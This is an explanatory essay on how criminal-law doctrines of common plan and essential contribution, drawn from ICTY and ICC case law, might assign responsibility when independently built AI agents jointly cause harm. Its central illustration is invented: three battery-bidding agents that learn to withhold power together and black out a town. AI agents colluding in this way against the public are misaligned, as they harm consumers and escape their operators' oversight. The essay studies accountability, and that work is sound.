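# Assigning responsibility when separately built AI agents cause harm together

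## What happens when separately built AI agents cause harm together

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as trading or ordering, with little human direction. Companies now run agents in markets and supply chains alongside other companies' agents. Agents built by different developers and run by different operators can together cause a harm that none of them would have caused alone and that no person agreed to. It is unsettled who should answer for such a harm. Two doctrines of criminal law are candidates for deciding this, because both deal with crimes that several people commit together. The first is the common plan, which is an agreement, express or tacit, between two or more people that leads to a crime when carried out. The second is the essential contribution, which is a part in the plan without which the participants could not have committed the crime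 in the way they did.

### Three batteries and a blackout

Suppose a town needs 100 megawatts of power one evening. Other suppliers provide 50, and three battery fleets can add 40 each. Each fleet sells its power through an AI agent with a separate operator and developer. A battery holds a limited charge, so power sold at six o'clock can't be sold at seven, when the price may be higher. An agent that waits for the better price is doing roughly what its operator bought it for. The town has enough power if one fleet withholds, but not if two do. That evening all three withhold, and the town is 50 megawatts short.

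| Fleets withholding | Power available | The town | Would one more fleet selling have kept the lights on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 170 MW | Lit | Already lit |
| One | 130 MW | Lit | Already lit |
| Two | 90 MW | Dark | Yes |
| Three | 50 MW | Dark | No |

The town is invented, but similar bidding software exists. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), gives the example of Tesla's Autobidder, which bids into the electricity market for the Hornsdale battery in South Australia.

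The blackout could have come about in at least three ways.

- In the agreed version, the three operators talked beforehand and settled that their fleets would withhold until the price rose. Each then set up its agent to do so.
- In the shared-forecast version, the operators never talked. But all three agents take price forecasts from one service, and that service pools the operators' private data, such as how much charge each fleet has left and when it expects to sell. Each agent therefore acts on knowledge of its rivals that it could not have got from the open market.
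- In the learned version there are no messages and no shared service. Each agent watched the market for months, adjusted its bids to whatever had paid best, and ended up withholding on tight evenings.

The megawatts and the harm to the town are the same in every version. An investigator with only the market's record of bids might not be able to tell the versions apart. Yet almost everyone would want to treat the operators in the agreed version more harshly than those in the learned version. It is harder to say what should happen in the two versions where nobody agreed to anything.

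### Who stands behind an agent

Nobody can sue or prosecute the agents themselves, because AI systems are not legal persons and cannot owe a duty, pay damages or serve a sentence. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, set out the position for civil claims in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues). Liability falls on the people and companies involved, as Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains. Nobody is vicariously liable for an AI as such, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), so an operator is not liable for its agent in the way that an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs. The town therefore needs a rule that makes the operator, or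 somebody else, directly liable.

Several parties could be responsible. A model developer trains the general-purpose model on which an agent runs. An agent developer turns that model into a product that can bid in a power market. An operator puts the agent to work and benefits from what it does. A platform, here the electricity market, sets the rules under which the agents interact. The European Union's AI Act divides duties similarly, among model providers, system providers and deployers. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that the outside companies that make the tools agents use often fit none of these roles, which leaves contracts as the main way to govern them. The forecasting service in the battery example could well be such a company. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, reports a longer list from the UK taskforce, which adds data providers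 and hosting suppliers.

So the town may face nine companies behind the three agents, plus the market and perhaps the forecaster. It may face fewer if agents from different developers run on the same model, which Reid and colleagues expect to be common. They also note that an operator usually cannot see which model its counterparties use.

### Why interaction makes it harder

Responsibility can be hard to assign even when a single faulty AI system causes harm and an investigator has only to find the fault and who introduced it or failed to catch it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from over 30 countries, concludes that it remains uncertain whether existing liability frameworks can deal adequately with harms from AI. It gives two main reasons. Such harms are difficult to trace to specific design choices,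 partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk, and responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. Agents that work with less human oversight add to the uncertainty.

Bengio and colleagues describe a single chain from the model down to the user. The battery example involves three such chains, and the harm arises from the interaction between them. This is a different kind of problem, because each agent may have worked exactly as its developer specified, leaving no fault to find. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) lists the legal rules that become hard to apply in such cases. A product defect claim requires a defect, but every component may meet its specification. A crime of intent requires someone who intended it, but collusion may emerge between agents without anyone intending it. A negligence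 claim requires a reasonably direct link between someone's act and the loss, but there may be no such link when a failure spreads through a network of agents that are each working properly.

Better records would help with some of this but not all. Reid and colleagues separate three reasons why an investigator may fail to find the cause of a failure among agents. The record may be incomplete, which is likely when each company keeps its own logs and nobody can join them up. The record may be complete but so tangled that the decisive step is hard to pick out. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable taken singly. They call this last case diffuse causation, and hold that one can attribute the harm only to the participating agents as a set. In the learned version, perfect logs from all three operators would show three agents waiting for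 a better price. (Whether it is reasonable to wait when the town is close to a shortage is another matter, and a good part of the dispute turns on it.)

Looking inside the agents may not show who is responsible. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) describes groups of interacting agents as "two-layered black boxes", with one opaque layer inside each agent and another in the interactions among them. *Operational Agency* (2026) suggests that when thousands of agents on a platform learn strategies from one another, harmful conduct may not be traceable to any single person's choices.

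Reid and colleagues observe that when agents coordinate on price, the operator usually gains at consumers' expense. An operator whose agent has learned to withhold supply sees good quarterly results and has little incentive of its own to investigate why.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Two older ideas help to say what has gone wrong here. People often run them together, but they are different.

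The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the *problem of many hands* in 1980, before AI agents raised it, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He observed that so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that it is difficult, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the result. He argued that individuals can still be responsible, and that each should be judged by two criteria: whether the person's act or omission was a cause of the outcome, and whether the person acted without ignorance or compulsion.

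Thompson's later essay *Designing Responsibility* (2017) examines the excuse that people in large organisations most like to give, which is that someone else would have done it if they hadn't. Everyone involved can use this excuse. Each battery operator can truthfully say that the town would have gone dark even if its own fleet had sold. If that clears one operator, it clears all three, and nobody is responsible for a blackout they caused together.

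Thompson's own remedy is for an organisation to appoint overseers in advance, with the knowledge and independence to spot dangerous structures, and to hold them to account if they do nothing. This carries over only partly to the batteries, because the three competing operators, unlike the staff of a government department, have no common superior. The nearest thing to an overseer is the market platform. Gardhouse and colleagues make the related point that when AI agents in general interact with agents from other sources, governing them takes information about the whole system that no single participant can get on its own.

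The *responsibility gap* is a problem of control that even one machine can create. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the ordinary rule that the operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. Responsibility passes to the operator with the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do and so gives the operator control. This rule breaks down when a machine keeps learning after it is sold. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody could have predicted what it would do. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such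 machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or live with harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

That conclusion is probably too strong, at least for the law. It rests on the manufacturer's inability to predict the particular act, but legal liability rarely requires such a specific prediction. The UK taskforce thinks it highly likely that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI does autonomously, unless "acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Thompson similarly holds executives responsible for a blunder they did not specifically foresee if they should have known that blunders of that kind were probable. Matthias allows, in a footnote, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning. No developer could have predicted that all three fleets would withhold on that one evening,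 but whether a developer could have predicted that bidding agents will sometimes all withhold at once is a much easier question.

When the agents in the blackout example learned the behaviour that did the damage, both problems arise, because many companies contributed and none of them directed that behaviour. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies both ideas to crimes that involve AI agents, and warns that an agent may commit a crime for which no one is responsible.

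### The legal terms

A *but-for cause* is something without which the harm would not have happened. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* summarises the taskforce's view that, in English civil law, a person is usually liable only for loss that their act or omission caused in this sense, and only if no intervening act breaks the chain of causation.

An *overdetermined harm* has more causes than it needed, so removing any one of them would not have prevented it. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a simpler example without overdetermination, from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, in which two factories pollute a river and the fish die only if both do. Each factory can blame the other, but each is a but-for cause, since the fish would have lived had either one held back. The same is true of the blackout when two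 fleets withhold. When the third joins in, the shortage gets worse, yet no fleet is a but-for cause of the blackout any more. To avoid this absurd result, Thompson, following the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. This test needs some adjustment for the batteries, because it takes two fleets withholding to darken the town, so no single fleet's act is sufficient.

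*Fault* means that a party intended the harm, knew of it, or failed to take the care a reasonable party in its place would have taken. Strict liability, which covers many claims for defective products, does not require fault, so a maker pays even if it was careful.

*Joint and several liability* and *proportionate liability* are two ways to divide damages among defendants. Suppose the blackout costs the town £9 million, and a court finds all three operators equally liable. Under proportionate liability, each owes £3 million. Under joint and several liability, each owes the town the full £9 million (though the town cannot collect it more than once), and whoever pays may then claim shares from the others. If one operator is bankrupt, the town loses £3 million under the proportionate rule, while under the joint rule the two solvent operators bear that loss. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that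 debate about AI has mostly ignored such tools and has alternated between blaming the person who gave the instruction and blaming the company that built the system.

*Criminal responsibility* exposes a person or company to punishment by the state, usually requires a guilty state of mind such as intent or knowledge, and demands a high standard of proof. *Civil responsibility* mainly concerns compensation, and a claimant generally has to show only that its case is more likely true than not. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) also mentions proposals for another civil remedy, which would make AI companies hand over profits they earned unjustly at other people's expense. The town's claim for £9 million is civil, but the common plan and the essential contribution come from criminal law. Anyone who applies them to the town's claim has to explain why rules about punishment should also determine compensation.

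An *agreement* is a meeting of minds, and it need not involve words. Two drivers who nod to each other and then block a road together have agreed to block it. In *tacit coordination*, parties settle into conduct that suits them all by reacting to one another, without communicating an agreement. The learned version is an example, and some experiments with pricing agents have produced the same thing. Tacit coordination is easily confused with tacit agreement, but only the latter is an agreement on the usual understanding, and it can be the basis for a common plan.

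### Four views and four questions

There are four main views on whom to hold responsible. On the first, developers and operators who knowingly set their agents working toward a shared end are parties to a common plan, and each is responsible for the whole harm. On the second, a court could infer an agreement among the operators from their parallel conduct if the circumstances make it unlikely that they acted independently. On the third, each company is responsible only for its own fault, so an operator would be liable for failing to take care with its own agent but not for what its rivals' agents did. On the fourth, every company whose agent contributed would be liable to the victim for the entire loss, even without a common plan, and the companies would settle their shares among themselves.

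These views differ on four questions. Do agents start coordinating when nobody planned it? If they do, can a court tell a shared plan from independent adaptation, when both may produce the same record of bids? Was any one party's contribution essential, given that the town would have lost power even without it? And what could the developers and operators have foreseen, or found out by testing, before they let the agents trade?

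## Common plan and essential contribution in criminal law

The doctrines of common plan and essential contribution set out when a person is guilty of a crime, such as a killing, that somebody else physically committed. They are exceptions to the normal rule that criminal courts punish people only for what they did themselves. Both took their present form in trials for war crimes and other mass violence, where the people who organise a crime seldom carry it out themselves.

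### Tadić and joint criminal enterprise

In June 1992 a group of armed Bosnian Serbs entered the village of Jaskići, in north-western Bosnia, and rounded up the men. Five villagers were dead when the group left. Duško Tadić was one of the armed men, but no evidence showed that he had personally killed any of the five, and his trial judges acquitted him of the killings. Appeals judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court, reversed the acquittal in *Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić* (1999). They started from the principle that criminal guilt is personal, then asked whether one person's acts can make another person guilty when both take part in a common criminal plan, and what state of mind the second person must have.

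The judges used the doctrine of joint criminal enterprise, which makes the members of a common criminal plan responsible for its crimes. According to *Notes on Joint Criminal Enterprise* (2017), their judgment was the first to set out and apply it. The judges drew largely on trials held after the Second World War and sorted the cases into three forms.

- In the basic form, all the members intend the same crime. If several people plan a murder, the one who only shows the killers to the house is as guilty of murder as the one who fires.
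- The systemic form covers organised ill-treatment, as in a concentration camp. A member of the staff is responsible if they knew what the camp was for and meant to further it.
- In the extended form, usually called the third form, one member commits a crime that was not part of the plan. The other members are guilty of it too if it was a natural and foreseeable consequence of carrying out the plan and they willingly took that risk.

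The judges convicted Tadić of the killings under the extended form. He had joined a plan to drive non-Serbs out of the region by inhumane treatment, which did not have to include killing anyone. But he could foresee that armed men emptying villages by force might kill some villagers, and he took part anyway.

The extended form can cover many of the charges in a case. In the trial of Milan Martić, a Serb leader in Croatia, the judges found that only deportation and related inhumane acts fell within the common purpose. They treated every other crime charged as a foreseeable consequence of that purpose, according to *Joint criminal enterprise* by the IRMCT, the body that took over the tribunal's remaining work. The further crime does not have to follow within a fixed period, according to a 2015 appeal ruling in the IRMCT's *Natural and foreseeable consequences*.

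The doctrine requires much less of the accused's actual conduct. The tribunal's trial judges in the Brđanin case, which the Case Matrix Network quotes, listed three elements: several people, a common plan that amounts to or involves a crime, and the accused's participation in it. The appeals judges in that case added in 2007 that the participation need not be necessary or even substantial, but must at least be significant. Under the tribunal's law, someone who only aided a crime, with no part in any plan, could be convicted only if their help had a *substantial* effect on it. Proof of a shared plan therefore lowered the contribution that the prosecution had to prove.

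Many lawyers accept this for the basic form, where every member wanted the crime. The extended form is more controversial, because it allows a murder conviction for someone who foresaw that a person might be killed but never intended it. In 2010 judges at the Cambodian tribunal for Khmer Rouge crimes refused to apply it because they found too little support for it in the post-war cases. The UK Supreme Court abandoned a similar rule of English law in *R v Jogee* (2016) and held that foresight of a crime is only evidence from which a jury may infer intent.

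### Control over the crime

The International Criminal Court (ICC), a permanent court that states created through a treaty called the Rome Statute, took a different approach. Article 25(3)(a) of the Statute covers anyone who commits a crime alone, "jointly with another or through another person". Committing a crime jointly is called co-perpetration, and each co-perpetrator is responsible for the whole crime. The Statute doesn't explain what "jointly" requires, so the court's judges borrowed a theory that the German jurist Claus Roxin had set out in the 1960s.

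Roxin argued that the perpetrators of a crime are the people who control whether and how it happens. Suppose one robber holds a guard at gunpoint while another empties the safe. Neither carries out or controls the whole robbery, but either could wreck it by walking away. Roxin called this shared control *functional control*. A friend who lent them a map has no such power, and so is an accessory.

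The court first adopted the theory in 2007, when pre-trial judges sent Thomas Lubanga to trial. Lubanga led an armed movement, the Union of Congolese Patriots, in the Ituri district of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and prosecutors accused him of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. The pre-trial judges held that only people with essential tasks have joint control over a crime, because only they could stop it by not doing their part.

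A year later, in the case against militia leaders Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo, pre-trial judges extended the theory to leaders who act through an organisation. Such a leader controls a crime if subordinates carry out orders almost automatically, since anyone who refuses is easy to replace. When several such leaders share a plan, the court calls them indirect co-perpetrators.

The theory also explains why one person is held responsible for what the others did. In the Lubanga verdict (ICC, 2012), the majority of the trial judges said that the group, rather than any one participant, controls the crime as a whole. The prosecution therefore doesn't have to show that the accused's contribution alone caused the crime. The agreement allows a court to attribute each person's part to all the others.

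### What counts as a common plan

The agreement behind a common plan can be tacit, so there may be no direct evidence of it. The ICC majority held that judges can infer it from circumstantial evidence. The 2007 decision had already mentioned one kind, the concerted action that follows the agreement. The court's latest restatement is the *Decision on the confirmation of charges against Mr Rodrigo Duterte* (2026), which sent the former president of the Philippines to trial over killings in his campaign against drugs. The judges wrote that the participants may arrange the plan beforehand or form it on the spot.

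The plan need not have a crime as its aim. Lubanga's lawyers argued that the plan must be criminal in itself, and that merely creating conditions in which crimes become likely is not enough. The majority disagreed and required only a "critical element of criminality". That phrase does not specify how likely the crime has to be, and the court has become stricter about this over time.

In 2007 it was enough that the participants had agreed to commit the crime only under certain conditions, or that they knew their lawful project risked leading to the crime and accepted that outcome. In 2012 the trial judges required a "sufficient risk" that the crime would follow in the ordinary course of events, and held that a low risk was not enough. The appeals judges, who upheld Lubanga's conviction in 2014, interpreted this to mean that carrying out the plan must be *virtually certain* to lead to the crime.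 The ICC's judges applied the same standard to Duterte and added that the plan need not have succeeded against every person it targeted.

Virtual certainty is a much stricter standard than the foreseeability that was enough to convict Tadić. If a commander sends troops to seize a village, it is foreseeable that some of them will loot. Looting becomes virtually certain, perhaps, if the commander sends them without pay or food and has watched them loot the last five villages. Under the Rome Statute, the commander is a co-perpetrator of the looting only in the second situation, and only if the other elements are also present.

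### The facts behind the plan in Lubanga

The trial judges found that Lubanga and his co-perpetrators had a plan to build an army and use it to take and keep political and military control of Ituri. They inferred the plan from what the men had done over about three years. From 2000, Lubanga and some of the later commanders were involved in sending young people from the Hema community to Uganda for military training. In August 2002 their forces took Bunia, the main town. Lubanga, by then the movement's highest authority, gave senior posts to Chief Kahwa, Floribert Kisembo and Bosco Ntaganda. Leaders of the movement then campaigned to persuade families to send their children to join. The new army absorbed recruits Kahwa had already been training at a camp called Mandro and added more camps.

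The criminal element was how these men raised their army, since raising an army was not in itself a crime under the Statute. A recruitment drive aimed at the young and kept up for about a year would, in the ordinary course of events, bring in children under 15.

The ICC found that the movement had trained children under 15 at its headquarters and at three camps, but it found the prosecution's evidence insufficient for another camp, at Kilo. A witness described a mother who stood crying at the entrance to that camp for days, asking for the return of her 12-year-old son. The judges considered this account but held that a single incident could not prove that children under 15 were trained there. They also rejected, as unsubstantiated, the claim that there had been 20 camps.

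The men had worked together before, held posts under one command, and pooled their recruits. Nobody had to produce a written plan, but the judges had plenty of evidence of dealings between the participants, so they did not have to rely on the fact that several people had behaved alike.

### The dispute over "essential"

The parties in Lubanga disagreed about how much an accused must have contributed and from what point in time to judge the contribution. The prosecution wanted the court to look at the role the accused was given when the plan was made. If that role was central, the prosecution argued, the actual contribution needed only to be substantial, meaning that the others would have had great difficulty committing the crime without it. The defence wanted a strict but-for test applied to what actually happened.

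The ICC majority accepted neither position in full. It held that the contribution must be essential, which depends on whether the accused performed an essential role under the common plan, given how the participants had divided the tasks. Judges should assess that role flexibly and case by case. Lubanga easily met the test because he was the movement's president and the army's commander-in-chief, and he helped plan the army's operations and supply it. A video from February 2003 shows him in uniform at the Rwampara camp, promising weapons after training to recruits, some of whom are plainly under 15.

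Two of the court's judges rejected the test itself. Judge Adrian Fulford, who presided over the Lubanga trial, argued in a separate opinion (ICC, 2012) that the words "jointly with another" do not require control over the crime. German law needs a sharp line between perpetrators and accessories because it gives accessories a lower range of sentences, but the Rome Statute has no such rule. He also thought the test would make judges speculate about whether a crime would still have happened if the accused had acted differently. Fulford would have required only coordination between the participants and a causal link, direct or indirect, between the accused's contribution and the crime. He still voted to convict, because both sides had argued the whole case under the 2007 test.

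The *Concurring Opinion of Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert* (2012), issued when the court acquitted Ngudjolo that December, also criticizes the control theory. She agreed that the theory has no basis in the Statute, and doubted that an international court should import one country's doctrine. She did not accept that perpetrators are always more blameworthy than accessories. A leader who orders a massacre is an accessory under Article 25(3)(b), yet may well deserve more blame than the soldier who fires. She also objected that the control theory is based on the accused's contribution to a *plan*, while the Statute refers to committing a *crime*. In her view, a joint perpetrator must contribute directly to the crime's material elements.

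Fulford's test would cover more people than the majority's, because an indirect contribution would be enough. Van den Wyngaert's test would exclude some of the planners the control theory was meant to cover.

The majority based its reply mostly on the structure of Article 25. The Statute separates those who commit a crime from those who contribute to it "in any other way", so, it reasoned, committing a crime must require more than contributing to it. If an accessory must have a substantial effect on the crime, a co-perpetrator must have a greater one. If the court lowered the threshold, a conviction for committing the crime would no longer identify those most responsible for it. The appeals judges agreed with the majority in 2014, and the court has kept the essential-contribution test since.

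Its wording has softened, though. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, sums up the case law as requiring that the plan would collapse, and the crime not happen, if the accused withdrew. The ICC's judges in Duterte, following earlier appeal judgments, also count a contribution as essential if without it the crime would have happened "in a significantly different way". This is easier to prove, because most organised crimes would have gone differently without one of their leaders. Duterte's lawyers pointed out that the killings carried on after he left the presidency. The judges called this irrelevant, since a person can make an essential contribution at any stage, including when the participants first conceive the plan. (The test is harder to apply to an overdetermined harm, such as the blackout when all three fleets withhold.)

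### Intent and knowledge

Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets the mental element for every crime that has no special rule. The accused must mean to do the act, and must either mean to cause its consequences or be aware that they *will* occur in the ordinary course of events.

Lawyers in the German tradition distinguish three attitudes to a consequence, which the Lubanga trial judges reviewed in the ICC's *Judgment pursuant to Article 74 of the Statute* (2012). A person may want the consequence, may not want it but know that it will necessarily follow, or may see that it could follow and go ahead anyway, reconciled to the possibility. Lawyers call the third attitude *dolus eventualis*, and it comes close to recklessness. The pre-trial judges had accepted all three in 2007, but the trial judges excluded *dolus eventualis* because the Statute uses the words "will occur", not "may occur", and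 because its drafting history suggests that the states deliberately left out recklessness.

This is a demanding standard. In July 2025, the court convicted Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona, a leader of the Anti-Balaka militia in the Central African Republic, of many crimes but not of rape. It accepted that sexual violence had taken place, but found that he had not been virtually certain that rape would occur. Minguet (2025), in *The ICC's Handling of Sexual Violence in the Yekatom and Ngaïssona Case*, calls this reasoning weak and objects that it overlooks how hard sexual violence is to prove. The prosecution would have had a much better chance under the Tadić standard, which requires only that the defendant took a foreseeable risk.

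A co-perpetrator must also know that their contribution to the plan is essential, as the ICC required of Lubanga. A supplier who is unaware that the whole operation depends on one delivery, for example, does not meet this condition.

### Aiding a crime and contributing to a group's crime

A person who falls short of co-perpetration may still be guilty as an accessory. Article 25(3)(c) covers anyone who aids, abets or otherwise assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. In Ngaïssona's case, prosecutors had charged him mainly as an indirect co-perpetrator, but the trial judges convicted him only as an accessory (Heinze 2025, *The Trial Judgment in Yekatom and Ngaïssona*). He had financed the militia, helped with its logistics and acted as its political front man. The judges convicted his co-accused, Alfred Yekatom, as a perpetrator because he had founded and led an armed group and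 had taken part in an attack. Their sentences were not far apart, at 15 years for Yekatom and 12 for Ngaïssona.

The judges also held that they did not have to assess whether Ngaïssona's help had any effect on the crimes. In Duterte, the ICC's judges likewise wrote that an effect is a sign that the accused assisted, but that the prosecution does not have to prove one. Heinze thinks this is too loose, because a rule with no threshold could catch marginal or even neutral help. Ngaïssona's lawyers, for example, said that part of his money was closer to humanitarian aid than to funding an armed struggle. Heinze favours asking at least whether the help raised the risk of the crime. As the law stands, the main limit on aiding is a narrow purpose requirement. The accused must aim to make the crime easier, but need not want each particular crime to happen or know its details.

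These rulings weaken the majority's argument in Lubanga. The majority reasoned that accessories must have a substantial effect on the crime, so co-perpetrators must contribute more than that. If accessories need no effect at all, perpetrators may still have to contribute more, but it no longer follows that their contribution must be close to essential. The case for the stricter test now depends largely on the claim that the court should reserve the word "commit" for those most to blame.

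Article 25(3)(d) covers intentionally contributing in any other way to the crime of a group acting with a common purpose. The contributor must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends to commit the crime. Knowledge is enough under this provision, whereas an aider must act for the purpose of facilitating the crime.

The ICC convicted Katanga under this provision in its *Judgment pursuant to article 74 of the Statute* (2014), with Judge Van den Wyngaert dissenting. The trial judges found that he lacked the control over his militia that would have made him a perpetrator of its attack on the village of Bogoro, but that he had helped get weapons to the fighters, knowing what they intended. The majority required his contribution to be significant, the same word the Yugoslavia tribunal used for joint criminal enterprise, and found that it was.

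### A checklist of elements

The table below lists the questions a court would ask under each doctrine. A "no" in the co-perpetration column rules out responsibility for jointly committing the crime, but not responsibility under either accessory column.

| Question | Joint criminal enterprise | Co-perpetration, Article 25(3)(a) | Aiding, Article 25(3)(c) | Group crime, Article 25(3)(d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
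| Who else must be involved? | At least one other person who shares the plan | At least one other person who shares the plan | Someone who commits or attempts the crime | A group acting with a common purpose |
| May the plan or purpose be tacit? | Yes | Yes | No plan needed | Yes |
| How closely must the plan lead to the crime? | It amounts to or involves a crime; in the extended form, a further crime was foreseeable | The crime was virtually certain to follow | Not applicable | The group's purpose included the crime |
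| How much must the accused contribute? | A significant amount | An essential part, without which the crime would have failed or gone significantly differently | Any assistance, with no minimum effect | A significant amount |
| What must the accused intend or know? | Shared intent; in the extended form, willingness to take the risk of the further crime | Intent, or awareness that the crime will occur in the ordinary course of events | The purpose of facilitating the crime, and awareness that it will occur | An intentional contribution, with either the aim of furthering the group's crimes or knowledge of its intention |
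| Must the accused know how important their own role is? | No | Yes | No | No |

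## The case for finding a common plan among developers and operators

Supporters of this view argue that a model developer, an agent developer and an operator can each act lawfully, with harm arising only when their components run together. A court that judges each component separately may find no wrongdoing, so people who wanted the harm could avoid liability by dividing the work. Finding a common plan prevents this because each member is responsible for the whole plan and, under the extended form of joint criminal enterprise, for foreseeable crimes outside it.

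### Winter on the programmers of autonomous weapons

*The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons* (Winter, 2021) makes a detailed argument of this kind about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. As soldiers and commanders make fewer decisions, the people who wrote the code make more, and Winter thinks they should bear more of the responsibility. Most of the usual charges against them would fail. Programmers rarely want a weapon to kill civilians, so they are unlikely to be direct perpetrators. They also rarely work to assist a particular war crime, which on his reading rules out a charge of aiding.

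He therefore turns to the extended form of joint criminal enterprise, which the judges used to convict Tadić, and divides it into five components.

1. There must be a common criminal purpose. The plan has to be criminal from the start, so a lawful plan that goes wrong is not enough. The group can be very loose, though. Winter cites a ruling of the Rwanda tribunal that people who have never met can share a common purpose.
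2. Another member must commit a further crime outside that purpose. With autonomous weapons he expects this to be an attack that fails to distinguish civilians from fighters, or one that harms civilians out of proportion to the military gain.
3. A reasonable person in the programmer's position would have foreseen the further crime as a natural consequence of the plan.
4. The programmer must actually have been aware of the risk. This is hard to show for someone who wrote code for navigation or fuel monitoring. It is easier for someone who taught the weapon to recognise enemy uniforms and knew where the software was weak.
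5. The programmer must have made a significant contribution. Writing code counts, even though it is lawful in itself. Hundreds or thousands of people may have worked on the software, so he proposes fitting weapons with black-box recorders and keeping a list of everyone who contributed, like the credits of a film.

Winter would have courts presume that programmers inside the armed forces can foresee such crimes and that programmers of general commercial software cannot. He wants no presumption either way for defence contractors. A contractor on secondment to a defence ministry would probably count as a member of the group, while a company that sells an energy-saving add-on to clients around the world would not.

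His first component limits the proposal more than he acknowledges. He suggests that programmers in uniform will usually share the purpose of preparing to fight an enemy, but preparing to fight is not a crime. His example of a plan to use autonomous weapons to occupy another state's territory unlawfully fits the component much better. The argument therefore applies to programmers who join a criminal campaign, who must be far fewer than those whose weapons might kill civilians.

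### The analyst, the engineer and the general

Coco describes a case in which the common plan approach works well. A general wants to use an AI targeting system in a city, although it has previously mistaken civilians for fighters. A data analyst manipulates data to hide these errors, a software engineer overrides the safeguards, and the general authorises the strike, which kills many civilians. All three act intentionally, each makes an essential contribution, and their plan is virtually certain to result in a crime. The International Criminal Court could convict them as co-perpetrators without using the extended form.

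A common plan is much harder to prove if the developers, officers and operators never colluded. Coco points out that they know different things, and that some developers finish their part months or years before anyone deploys the system. Winter has a partial answer, since the Rwanda tribunal accepted that a member of a common plan may be far removed from the crimes. But he concedes that programmers often write software before any plan exists, and that a court could then hardly find that they should have foreseen the crime. Someone who keeps updating the software after learning what it is for has a weaker defence. This could be common with AI agents, which developers may revise many times after release.

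A second difficulty is that AI systems are unpredictable, so a developer can say nobody could have foreseen what a particular system did. Winter has a good reply, from the Yugoslavia tribunal's case against Milomir Stakić, a wartime leader in the Bosnian town of Prijedor. The authorities there used a platoon made up largely of convicted criminals to transport Muslim prisoners. The judges held that anyone who knew of this arrangement had accepted the likelihood of grave harm, although nobody could have said which prisoner would suffer it. Someone who releases a weapon with known weaknesses is in a similar position.

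Winter also argues that machine learning might make weapons more predictable than soldiers, and mentions AlphaGo, a program that won 99.8% of its games of Go against rival programs. This is weak evidence, because a high win rate in a board game with fixed rules is a poor guide to behaviour in a city, or in a market full of other agents that are also learning. The comparison with the convoy doesn't depend on this argument.

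The extended form makes one person responsible for a crime that *another person* committed. If a machine did the act by itself and no human had the required state of mind, then, as Coco argues, there is no crime for the others to share. Winter cannot answer this objection. He accepts its premise, calls the developer's liability contingent, and says that the court must first establish the guilt of whoever deployed the weapon. Yet he also says that an accidental violation by that person would be enough, which is difficult to reconcile with having to prove their guilty mind. This is a serious problem because he proposed the doctrine to avoid a responsibility gap, and that gap is widest when a machine does something that nobody chose.

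Another, more practical obstacle is that the Rome Statute does not include joint criminal enterprise, and Coco doubts that many states have it in their laws implementing the Statute. Winter knows that the International Criminal Court rejects the extended form but argues that international law should accept it.

Coco sees more promise, at least for suppliers, in the Statute's provision on contributing to a group's crime. It could cover a technology company that keeps maintaining an AI system for a client, knowing that the client intends to use it for crime. The company wouldn't have to share the client's plan, but there would still have to be a group of humans who had one.

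### What a single programmer controls

In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, Bo (2024) examines programmers' direct responsibility, which does not depend on anyone else's guilt. She covers self-driving cars as well as weapons, and begins with an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Accident investigators faulted both the safety driver and the company. Prosecutors charged the driver and dropped the case against Uber.

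Bo thinks the law should not treat programmers as too remote from such deaths. Under her test, a programmer can be responsible for a risk they could understand and foresee, if preventing it was part of their job. A badly designed algorithm for recognising objects would usually meet this test. Mistakes by the people who label the training data usually would not, because the programmer could not have foreseen them. If a system keeps learning from real traffic, the programmer's responsibility depends on whether they could have foreseen the particular risk.

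Bo reaches a different result for connected machines. Cars may soon share what their sensors detect, so one car could crash because another sent it bad data. She concludes that such failures cannot be attributed to a single programmer, because they may lie outside any one programmer's duties and control. The battery agents raise the same problem, since each may work as its developer intended. Her test might still cover a developer whose job included trying out the agent alongside other agents.

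Even then, a prosecutor needs someone to charge. Weigend notes in *Forms of Robot Liability* that liability for inadequate programming or testing is an adequate solution only if a reckless or negligent individual can be identified.

### Carelessness as a joint act

Some criminal lawyers would drop the requirement of a plan to commit a crime. Under *negligent co-perpetration*, people who jointly undertake a risky activity are each responsible for the harm that results, even if only one of them caused it or nobody can tell which one did. This would solve several of the problems above, because prosecutors would not have to prove a criminal purpose or any intent.

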